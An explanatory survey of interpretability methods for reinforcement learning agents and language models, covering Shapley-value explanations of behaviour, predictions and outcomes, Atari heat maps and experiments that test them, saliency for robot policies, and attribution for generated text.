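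Beechey and colleagues demonstrate the error with Gridworld-A, a grid with two columns and three rows. Both squares in the top row are goals. The agent starts in one of the bottom squares, states 1 and 2, and the squares above them are states 3 and 4. Each action has a reward of −1, and reaching a goal adds 10. The best action in every state is north, which gives a return of 8 from states 1 and 2, two steps from a goal, and 9 from states 3 and 4. The agent visits all four states equally often.

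In state 1, both coordinates are 1, and the coalition values are as follows:

| Known features | States that match | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| x | 1, 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| y | 1, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| x and y | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Learning y lowers the predicted return by 0.5, whether or not x is already known, so y gets a prediction score of −0.5 and x gets 0. Both features have an outcome score of 0, because the agent goes north and earns 8 whatever it knows. The −0.5 is correct as a prediction score, since being in the bottom row means a lower return than average, but seeing the y coordinate does not make the agent perform worse.

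In noughts and crosses, the same method misses features that matter. The agent plays against a perfect opponent, so it can never win, and it draws every game if it plays optimally. A draw is worth 0 and a loss −1, so the value function is zero in every state the agent reaches, and SHAP gives all nine squares a score of zero. But in the position that Beechey and colleagues analyse, the opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent loses unless it blocks the third square. The outcome scores are highest for those two marks, because an agent that could not see them might play elsewhere and lose.

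### What decides an action and what earns return

Explaining the policy instead of the value function does not reveal what matters for performance either. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right, although turning left would lead to the destination just as quickly. At the second junction, the sign shows a left arrow and 2 miles. Turning left there leads to the destination, and turning right takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip. The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A.

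For each of the three explained quantities, the direction and the distance get the same score:

| Junction | Explained quantity | Neither known | One known | Both known | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| First | Actual return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
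| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Second | Actual return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |

The behaviour scores are the same at both junctions, because the sign determines the turn at both. The outcome scores show that only the second sign increases the vehicle's return. Without that sign, the vehicle would turn the wrong way half the time, and its average return would be 4, the mean of 9 and −1. Someone deciding which sign to repair first would want the outcome scores.

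Direction and distance get equal credit because removal is on-manifold and, on this route, each can be inferred from the other. Beechey and colleagues also consider a vehicle that ignores the distance and turns at random when it can't see the direction. For that vehicle, the direction gets all the credit, 0.5 for the first turn and 5 for the return from the second junction.

Behaviour scores can also mislead because they cover one action at a time. In one state of Gridworld-C, another small grid from Beechey and colleagues, knowing x raises the probability of the best action, north, more than knowing y does. But x and y contribute equally to the return, because knowing x also makes the worst action, east, more likely. The scores for north don't show how the agent splits the remaining probability among the other actions.

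In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, a single clue gets scores with opposite signs. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. It first guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue leaves only AB and BA, so it helps the agent choose its next guess and gets large positive scores for both behaviour and outcomes. Its prediction score is strongly negative because it lowers the predicted return. It leaves two possible codes, whereas if no letter had been in the right place, the code could only have been BB.

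### Outcomes in one state and in a whole task

The outcome scores above are local: the agent lacks features only in the state being explained. Beechey and colleagues (2025) work out the returns for Gridworld-B, an example in which the agent has to choose between directions. The agent is equally likely to start in state 1 or in state 2, which is directly east of state 1. From state 1, the agent must first go east because the way north is blocked. From state 2, it goes north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. Each action again earns a reward of −1, even if the agent runs into a wall and stays where it is, and reaching the goal adds 10.

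Half of all episodes start in state 1, and every episode passes through the other three states. State 1 therefore accounts for one seventh of all visits, and each of the others accounts for two sevenths. If the agent knows neither coordinate, it goes east with probability 1/7 and north with probability 6/7. In state 1, it then needs seven attempts on average to go east, after which it earns 7 from state 2, for a total of 0. The other returns follow in the same way:

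| Known features | Chance of east in state 1 | Return from state 1 | Chance of north in state 2 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 | 0 | 6/7 | 6.83 |
| x | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| y | 1/3 | 4 | 2/3 | 6.5 |
| x and y | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

In state 1, x has a score of 4 and y has a score of 2. In state 2, their scores are about 0.33 and −0.17. Knowing only y is worse in state 2 than knowing nothing, because it narrows the possibilities to states 1 and 2, which makes going east more likely. The −0.17 is a real loss of return, unlike the −0.5 for y in Gridworld-A.

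Global outcome scores measure how much a feature contributes to the whole task. Beechey and colleagues compute them by removing the feature in every state, so that the agent acts with partial information until the episode ends. In Gridworld-B, an agent that starts in state 1 and never knows either coordinate earns −0.5 instead of 0, because it also wastes steps on its way north. The scores are then averaged over the states the agent visits. They report global scores of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, and suggest using such scores to decide, for example, which parts of a road system to improve for autonomous vehicles.

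The same kind of average is useless for behaviour and predictions. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's average score is zero if each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. This is because each score measures a difference from the average over those same states, and the differences cancel out. In Gridworld-A, for example, y has a prediction score of −0.5 in the bottom row and 0.5 in the middle row, and the agent spends equal time in both, so its average is zero. Averaging the absolute values of the scores avoids this but doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the explained quantity.

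### Explaining the scores themselves

Even an exact score shows only how much a feature contributed, not why. In the Taxi domain, a standard test problem, an agent drives a taxi around a grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. The state consists of the taxi's x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Each action reduces the agent's reward by 1. A correct delivery also adds 20, and trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place subtracts another 10.

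Beechey and colleagues examined a state in which the taxi has not yet reached the passenger. The passenger's location contributes a lot to the return, as expected, but the destination has a negative outcome score. This score comes from coalitions in which the agent knows the destination but not the passenger's location, which makes it more likely to drive towards the destination too early. The agent doesn't make this mistake when it follows the full policy.

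They also found that y contributed more than x, and argued that an agent that knows x but not y might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong row and receive the penalty. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that the values for x and y had been accidentally swapped, and that x contributes more. In their view, the original reasoning covered only some of the coalitions that a Shapley value averages over, but was not entirely wrong. The episode shows that even the people who designed the method can easily find a convincing explanation for a wrong value.

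A Minesweeper example shows how to check such an explanation. The game has 16 squares, two hidden mines and about 175,000 possible states. In two successive positions, the opened square in column 4, row 2 had by far the highest outcome score. Only that square's number revealed exactly where the second mine was, whereas several squares revealed the first mine.

In the later position, the two unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. Beechey and colleagues suspected that knowing a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which ends the game if there is a mine. Outcome scores alone could not confirm this explanation because it is about the agent's behaviour, so they tested it with behaviour scores. For each unopened square, they calculated how much knowing it was unopened contributed to the probability of opening it. The contributions were positive, which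 supports their explanation.

In the same game, prediction scores instead tend to be positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones, because positions with more unopened squares usually leave more doubt about where the mines are. These scores help to judge how well a game is likely to go, but they don't show which square the agent needs for its next move.

In some problems, though, prediction scores match what the agent should do. Beechey and colleagues describe a game with two dice, in which the agent may reroll either die, both or neither. After each action, the game ends with probability 0.5, and a total of 10 or more earns a reward of 1. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and rerolls everything else. In all 36 states, a die has a negative prediction score exactly when this policy rerolls it. For a roll of 3 and 6, the 3 has a score of −0.22 and the 6 has 0.23. The scores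 match the policy in this game because the agent can directly replace a feature that lowers its predicted return. In Gridworld-A, a negative score for y doesn't mean the agent should change its action.

### What earlier applications had explained

Before SVERL, researchers had applied SHAP to agents that control traffic lights, handle emergencies in power grids, dock ships and do other tasks. Beechey and colleagues reviewed this work and found that none of it explained outcomes. Most of it explained behaviour by applying SHAP to the policy, as He and colleagues did for the drone controller. This showed which features led to an action, but not whether the action was good.

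The studies of power-grid emergencies and one of the traffic-light studies applied SHAP to a value function, so their scores explain the agent's predicted return. Reading those scores as reasons for the agent's actions or success would repeat the mistake from Gridworld-A. The scores also depend on off-manifold removal, because these studies used the standard SHAP software.

SHAP's averaging causes a further problem when a policy outputs one of several separate actions. Suppose the software represents north, east, south and west by the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. If half of the matching states call for north and half for south, the average is 1, which means east. Numbering the actions differently would change the result. Explaining the probability of each action avoids this, because an average of probabilities is still a probability. Another traffic-light study did use probabilities, but according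 to Beechey and colleagues it did not specify which states its averages covered, so it is unclear what its scores are measured against. The drone controller's commands are continuous, so averaging them makes sense.

More recent work often still explains behaviour. For example, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses on-manifold removal but divides the policy's output among the state features. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the agent makes decisions, but the scores don't measure what the agent needs to perform well.

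### Limits of the framework

Outcome scores measure the benefit of knowing a feature's value, which is different from the benefit of the feature having that value. In Gridworld-A, an agent one row higher earns one more point, but y has an outcome score of zero because knowing it doesn't change any action. Similarly, a delivery robot's return may depend heavily on its battery charge, but if the robot can't recharge and would drive the same route anyway, the charge has an outcome score of zero. Someone who wants to know everything the robot's success depends on, including features that don't affect its actions, needs to explain a different quantity.

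Local outcome scores may also be uninformative for agents that make many quick decisions. In Gridworld-B, missing information in state 1 greatly lowers the return because the agent stays there and repeatedly runs into the wall. A drone that receives ten images a second is unlikely to revisit exactly the same state. If it lacked a feature for a tenth of a second, it could usually correct its course at the next step, so the feature would get a score near zero even if the drone could not fly without it. Global scores avoid this problem, but they require estimating how the drone would perform without the feature for the whole flight.

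All of these explanations also start from a particular state. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, point out that some faults appear only as patterns across many episodes. They imagine a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each recommendation may be fine by itself, so explaining a single action would not explain the fault. They propose measuring the pattern with a number computed from the whole policy, such as the average probability of playing that song, and adapting SVERL's outcome method to explain this number instead of the return. They have not yet implemented this method.

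The published examples are small because exact scores take a lot of computation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, note that each of the $2^n$ coalition values is itself an average over the states. They checked their estimates of outcome scores against exact values in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. In larger versions of their test problems, they could compute exact values only for behaviour and predictions. They also say user studies are still needed to find out whether the explanations help people understand agents.

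The features in the examples also mean something individually, such as a coordinate, a clue or a passenger's location, whereas a single pixel in a camera image rarely does. With on-manifold removal, a pixel's value can usually be predicted from its neighbours, so removing it changes almost nothing, and the credit for an object is spread thinly over all its pixels. When there are thousands of features, Beechey and colleagues suggest treating groups of them as players. For images, the scores would then depend on how the image is divided into regions, as they did for the captioning model.

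## What a heat map of an agent shows

Computing Shapley values for every pixel on a screen takes too long, so researchers usually use heat maps to explain agents that see images. Most of this work uses Atari console games, in which the agent sees the same screen as a human player.

### What takes the place of the class score

Many Atari agents are actor-critic networks, which have two kinds of output. The actor outputs a score for each action, which a softmax turns into the policy's probabilities, and the critic outputs a value estimate.

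In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) applied Grad-CAM to the actor, replacing the class score with the chosen action's score before the softmax. They also replaced the final ReLU with an ELU, which keeps positive values and compresses negative ones to between −1 and 0. The score before the softmax has the same drawback as in Cai's photograph of the cat and the dog. An enemy ship that raises the scores of "left" and "right" equally can be bright in the map for "left" without making the agent any more likely to choose left over right.

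Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used no gradients. They blur a small area of the current frame and measure how much the network's output changes. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives 256 measurements for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Write $I$ for the original frame, $I'$ for the frame with a blur around one position, $u$ for the list of all action scores before the softmax, and $V$ for the critic's estimate. The position then gets one value in a map of the policy and another in a map of the value function:

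$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a hot area in the value map may raise or lower the predicted return. The policy map also combines the score changes of all actions instead of showing only the chosen action's. If a blur raises the scores of all six actions by 1, the softmax gives the same probabilities as before, but the map gets a value of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 = 3$.

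A third approach hides whole objects. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) detects the objects on the screen and paints over one at a time with the background colour. The Q-value is the predicted return from taking a particular action, and an object's score is the Q-value with the object minus the Q-value without it. In Ms. Pac-Man, hiding a pellet should lower the Q-value and hiding a dangerous ghost should raise it, as *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) points out. These scores are easy to read, but hiding objects one at a time can miss some that matter. If two ghosts block the same corridor, hiding only one may barely change the Q-value, so both get a score near zero. Shapley values avoid this because they also account for the Q-value when both ghosts are hidden.

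| Map | Method | Explained quantity | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the actor | Takes gradients | Score of the chosen action | Negative values compressed |
| Perturbation map of the policy | Blurs an area | Scores of all actions together | None |
| Perturbation map of the value function | Blurs an area | Predicted return | None |
| Object map | Paints over an object | Q-value of one action | Positive or negative |

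### From a hot region to a strategy

Researchers often use these maps to explain how an agent plays. In BeamRider, a shooting game, Weitkamp and colleagues found that the map stayed bright on the icons for the agent's three torpedoes, even when the chosen action did not fire one. They took this to mean that the agent had not learned to use torpedoes properly. In Seaquest, the agent's submarine ran out of oxygen while the map showed no direct activation on the oxygen gauge. The researchers suggested that the agent had never connected the gauge with the end of the game.

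Such readings usually go through the following steps:

1. A region of the map is hot.
2. Therefore, the network's output depends on the pixels in that region.
3. The region contains a particular object, so the agent has learned to recognize that object.
4. The agent follows a strategy that involves the object, such as aiming a ball at a gap in a wall.

A perturbation map is good evidence for step 2 because it directly measures how the output responds to a change in the pixels, though only for one frame and one kind of change. Step 3 needs more evidence, because the network may respond to the object only in that place, or to something else there. To find out, one would have to move the object and see whether the highlighted region moves with it. Step 4 is about what the agent does over many frames, but a map describes one output for one frame. An agent that aims at a gap and one that repeats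 a memorized series of moves could produce the same map.

An agent may still be using what is in a dark region of the map. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the built-in opponent in Pong over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map was bright on the agent's paddle and dark on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of actions. But the method blurs only the current frame, and this agent's network has a memory of earlier ones, so an agent that had been following the ball could still estimate its position. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters and report preliminary experiments on it. Blurring the ball in many consecutive frames would help distinguish the two explanations.

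Some maps have no obvious interpretation. In one Pong map from Weitkamp and colleagues, the whole field was faintly bright except for the ball, and some Seaquest maps looked random. They suggest that the random-looking maps could mean the agent had no preference between actions. Distinguishing this from a failure of the method would require a separate measurement of the agent's preferences. They leave quantitative tests to future work.

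### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test their interpretations of heat maps. They looked at 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of heat map. Eleven of these papers made a total of 46 claims about agents based on such maps. In all 46, the researchers took hot areas to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 (87%) they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

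Atrey and colleagues make such claims testable by writing them in a fixed form. Each claim names the objects that are hot, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. They then change the state of the game using ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. Because the game draws the new screen, the image is still one that the game could produce. Blurring or painting over pixels can create impossible screens, which is the same problem as with off-manifold removal.

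They used object, perturbation and Jacobian maps to test agents in two games, Breakout and Amidar. A Jacobian map shows the gradient of the network's output with respect to each input pixel.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce behind the wall and destroy many bricks. In one map the tunnel was hot, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the heat should follow the tunnel when the whole pattern of bricks moves sideways, but the tunnel became less hot when the bricks moved left and hotter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not preserve the heat pattern either.

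The heat therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the map is not evidence that the agent can aim at tunnels wherever they appear. The agent might still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. Atrey and colleagues measured how the heat changed, not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as hot on the heat map as the player's figure. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have learned to use the score as a guide to its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, kept it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. The changes reduced the agent's reward, mostly because it died early, and the resets and random numbers reduced it most. But the heat on the score stayed close to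 its original pattern.

The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but its brightness did not show how badly the agent would play with a wrong score. Atrey and colleagues measured how far the reward and the heat each departed from the original game, and correlated the two. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps, −0.10 to −0.02 for perturbation maps, and 0.26 to 0.29 for Jacobian maps. The paper describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table lists three of the four as significant. All the correlations are weak, since even the highest, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

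Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, object maps did not support the impression that enemies became hotter as they approached the player, a pattern that would fit an agent that watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. For one of the five enemies, the heat rose slightly as it came closer (a correlation of −0.28 with distance), for another it fell slightly (0.12), and for the other three there was no significant relationship. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the heat on them showed no significant trend.

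They report the same conclusion for the other maps, but the evidence from perturbation maps is less clear. In the recorded frames, all five enemies were slightly hotter when they were closer to the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. After the enemies were moved, a significant relationship remained only for the first enemy (−0.13), which also had the largest sample. Even this doesn't show that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because a blur centred on an enemy next to the player also covers part of the player, whose figure is almost always hot.

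Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps can suggest what to investigate but cannot establish why an agent acts as it does. Their experiments show that a plausible interpretation can fail a simple test, and almost none of the 46 claims had been tested. The experiments cover only two games and one type of agent without memory, so they don't show that most published interpretations are wrong.

### Comparing perturbation maps

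The choice of method matters even for step 2. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five kinds of perturbation map on agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. The agents were deep Q-networks, which compute a Q-value for every action and normally choose the one with the highest value.

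Their first test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should then change a lot. Most of the methods passed, but the maps that Greydanus and colleagues designed changed little when the output layer became random. Huber and colleagues traced this to measuring all actions together. Measuring only the chosen action made the maps much more dependent on the output layer, while painting areas black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference.

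The second test measured how quickly the agent's output recovers when the most important pixels return. It starts with a screen that is black or filled with random values and reveals 84 of the 7,056 pixels at a time, hottest first. The score is the area under the curve of this recovery. Huber and colleagues chose this over deleting the hottest pixels first because deletion is too similar to how perturbation maps are made.

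They measured two outputs. The first was the Q-value of the agent's original action, divided by its value for the complete screen. The second was the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. The difference matters because a feature can change all Q-values without affecting the agent's choice. For example, if hiding the displayed score lowers the Q-values of two actions from 10 and 9 to 6 and 5, the agent still chooses the first action. The averages for Ms. Pac-Man were:

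| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity (black squares) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA (effects specific to the chosen action) | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE (random masks) | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (image segments, SLIC version) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
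| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

How faithful a map appears can depend on what replaces the missing pixels. On black screens, Occlusion Sensitivity did best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. On random screens, both did worse than a random map, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders random maps had the best advantage scores. When Huber and colleagues switched Occlusion Sensitivity from black squares to grey ones, its Q-value score on random screens rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its results on black screens fell to about the level of a random map.

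The scores also need careful interpretation. The complete screen's Q-value counts as 1, so an average of 3.08 means the network predicted a higher return from some partly black screens than from the complete one. The results varied greatly between states, with standard deviations often larger than the averages.

Huber and colleagues found that all the methods except SARFA regularly highlighted the displayed score. In SVERL's terms, the score may affect predictions but not behaviour, and a map of Q-values combines both effects.

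### Newer maps for robots

Researchers now make similar maps for vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, π0.5. For each frame they explain, they blur 100 random selections of image patches. A patch's score is the average squared change in the robot's predicted movement when that patch is blurred. Explaining a frame this way takes about 5.2 seconds, while the model takes 0.08 seconds to choose a movement.

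They then calculated what share of the highest-scoring patches lay on things that should not matter, such as walls, reflections or unrelated objects. Across 41 simulated tasks, success rates tended to be lower when this share was higher (correlation −0.77). This suggests that the maps can help find unreliable policies. But the correlation is the strongest of five they computed with different cut-offs, and many of the tasks were unlike those in training. An unfamiliar task could make the robot fail and also make it react to the background, without one causing the other. Changing only the background and counting successes would test this more directly.

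Zhang and colleagues also altered the irrelevant regions and checked whether larger changes in the robot's movement came with larger changes in the map. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for three kinds of alteration, compared with 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for maps made from the model's attention weights. Their method has an advantage in this comparison because it builds its maps from changes in movement.

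All of these scores describe the robot's next movement, which may not determine whether it succeeds. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, compared effects on movement with effects on success in 30 simulated tasks, using another model, OpenVLA-OFT. For each phase of a task, they ranked the model's inputs (two camera views, the robot's own position and the instruction). One ranking was based on how much the movement immediately changed when an input was replaced. For another, they reran the whole task with different inputs replaced and used Shapley values to divide the success rate among the inputs.

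Kim and Park then replaced the top-ranked inputs and scored each ranking by how much success the robot lost, with higher scores meaning a better ranking. The ranking by immediate change scored 0.670, the ranking by success 0.810 and a random ranking 0.278. Immediate changes therefore identify much but not all of what matters. A simpler method that replaced one input at a time and counted successes scored 0.780, which was not clearly different from 0.810. Most of the improvement on this test may therefore come from measuring success rather than from the Shapley values. The study ranked whole inputs, not image regions, so it is only indirect evidence about heat maps.

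### Testing what a map suggests

A heat map proves little by itself, but it can help researchers decide what to test. Greydanus and colleagues showed this with agents they had deliberately trained to rely on a cue: pixels added to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would most likely make. According to their paper, the maps helped non-experts recognize that these agents were playing well for the wrong reasons.

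Usually nobody knows in advance what the agent relies on, so what the map suggests has to be tested in a separate experiment. One of the three tested claims that Atrey and colleagues found came from Raghuram Annasamy and Katia Sycara, whose visualizations of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it was memorizing Pac-Man's positions, and possibly those of the ghosts and other objects. An experiment can check this by adding a new pellet next to the agent's path. The agent should eat the pellet if it looks for pellets and pass it by if it is repeating a memorized route.

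Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet next to a route that the agent had followed in training. The agent did not collect it and repeated the same actions as before. This suggests that the agent had memorized the route, although an agent that does look for pellets might also skip one if it predicted that the detour would lower its total reward. That explanation would be less likely if the agent also ignored pellets placed at several points along the route, including directly beside it when no ghosts were near.

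Annasamy and Sycara ran a similar test in Space Invaders, where the agent preferred to shoot from the far left. This worked well against the usual triangular formation of ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still tried to shoot from the left and failed to clear the ships. This result strengthens the case for memorization because the disadvantage of a detour can't explain it.

Researchers could test the Seaquest agent's response to the oxygen gauge in the same way, by taking a state in which the submarine is deep underwater, changing only the oxygen level, and comparing the probability that the agent moves up. If the probability stayed the same at every oxygen level across many such states, this would support the idea that the agent had not learned what the gauge means. If it rose as the oxygen ran out, the cold region in the map would have been misleading.

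## Explaining generated text

A language model that writes a ten-token answer makes ten predictions, one for each token. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each generated token is the output of one prediction and an input to all later ones. An attribution therefore depends on which predictions it explains and whether it can assign importance to tokens the model generated earlier.

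### Three questions about one translation

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". One can ask at least three questions about this answer:

| Question | Explained quantity | What can receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| What predicts the next token? | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt and prefix |
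| Which prompt words matter, given the prefix? | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt only |
| Which prompt words shaped the whole answer? | Log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | Prompt only |

For the first question, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because these words make an adjective likely. For the second, the prefix stays in the input but gets no score, and most of the credit goes to "black". For the third, "dog" should matter too, since the answer includes "chien". The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the actual earlier tokens. The scores therefore show which prompt words made this particular text likely, not what the model would have written without them.

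Nguyen calls the setting of an explanation its Attribution Contract and defines it by five choices, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- Score: the explained quantity, such as the probability of a token or its logit, the raw score before the softmax.
- Conditioning: what keeps its actual value throughout the calculation.
- Output: the part of the result to explain, such as one token or the whole answer.
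- Process: how the model generates its output, for example from left to right.
- Eligible features: the parts that can receive credit.

The contract does not say which question to ask, which depends on what the explanation is for.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarizes a document and includes a fact that the document does not contain. To find out why, someone computes an attribution for the invented word, with the document and the summary so far as inputs. Most of the credit goes to the words just before the invented one, and little to the document. These scores are not enough to show that the document played no part and that the model made up the fact from its own earlier words.

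Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The attribution shows what predicts the next token, but the conclusion is about the document. To study the document's role, one has to keep the summary generated so far fixed and score only the document. If one passage then stands out, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous, the problem may lie in that passage rather than in how the model continues its own text.

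Some passage will always rank first, so the ranking alone does not show that the document mattered much. If the method satisfies completeness, the document's scores add up to the change in the explained quantity when the document replaces its reference input and the prefix stays the same. A total near zero then means that the document made little net difference at this step.

### Testing the choices on a language model

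Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 questions from a public dataset. The answers had at most 16 tokens, and the model always chose the most probable next token.

The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It moves in a straight line from a reference input $r$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way. Each feature's score is its average gradient times its total change:

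$$A_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The averaging helps where the output has levelled off, as with He and colleagues' function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$ at $x = 2$. From $x = 0$ to $x = 2$, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives 1, the same as the Shapley value. For smooth functions, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, so the method has completeness. In a language model, the inputs are embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and Nguyen used all-zero vectors as the reference.

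When all tokens could receive credit, the absolute scores divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The template tokens mark the parts of a chat. Much of their share fell on the marker at the beginning of the text, which attracts attention in many language models although it carries no content. The prefix received slightly more than the question, so anyone who took this as an explanation in terms of the prompt would commit the self-attribution fallacy. The 29% applies only to short answers, because the first token of an answer has no prefix and a token deep in a long answer has a prefix of hundreds of tokens.

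Nguyen then kept the prefix fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared on average only 56% of their top five tokens. The ranking changed because the gradients are now computed on inputs with the full prefix, instead of one that gradually appears along with the prompt. Deleting the prefix's scores without fixing the prefix would have left the ranking unchanged.

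The choice of score mattered about as much. For the same token, rankings based on the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, those based on the logit and the probability 0.62, and those based on the log-probability and the probability 0.47. The logit reflects only the chosen token, while the other two also depend on its competitors, as in Cai's photograph of the cat and the dog. The low correlation between the probability and its own logarithm is more surprising. At any single input, their gradients differ only by a factor,

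$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p,$$

so they rank the tokens identically. Integrated Gradients, however, averages over many inputs, and the factor $p$ gives more weight to those at which the chosen token is already likely.

### When the scores do not add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Along the path from the reference to the actual input, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. Gradients do not capture these jumps. For example, if an output is 0 until the input is halfway along the path and 1 from there on, its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 although the output has changed by 1.

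To measure this, Nguyen either let the router choose again at each point on the path or froze the choice it had made for the actual input. The residual is the part of the change in output that the scores miss, as a percentage of the total change. These are the medians over 60 questions:

| Points on the path | Router chooses again | Choice frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

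Freezing the choice of experts removed much of the error, which suggests that jumps between experts were its main source. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in smaller trials. But freezing also changes the function being explained, because the frozen model may process the reference input with experts that the real model might not have chosen. The scores therefore divide up a somewhat different change in output.

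Attributions can still rank tokens usefully when they don't add up. In a deletion test, Nguyen removed the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the explained quantity fell. An insertion test revealed the tokens in the same order and measured how quickly it rose. The attributions did better than random orders for 91% of the generated tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The residual correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). However, a random order is easy to beat, and the tests don't check the sizes of the scores, which the shares of 29% and 25% depend on.

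### Influence that passes through earlier words

Keeping the prefix fixed causes a different problem when a model reasons in steps. Suppose the prompt is about Ann, who has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 − 5 = 7". Once "12 − 5 =" is in the prefix, the 3 and the 4 in the prompt hardly affect the last number directly; they matter because they led to the 12.

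*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that traces how the prompt influences the answer indirectly, through the sentences generated in between. CAGE first uses an existing attribution method to attribute each generated sentence to everything before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. Finally, it multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

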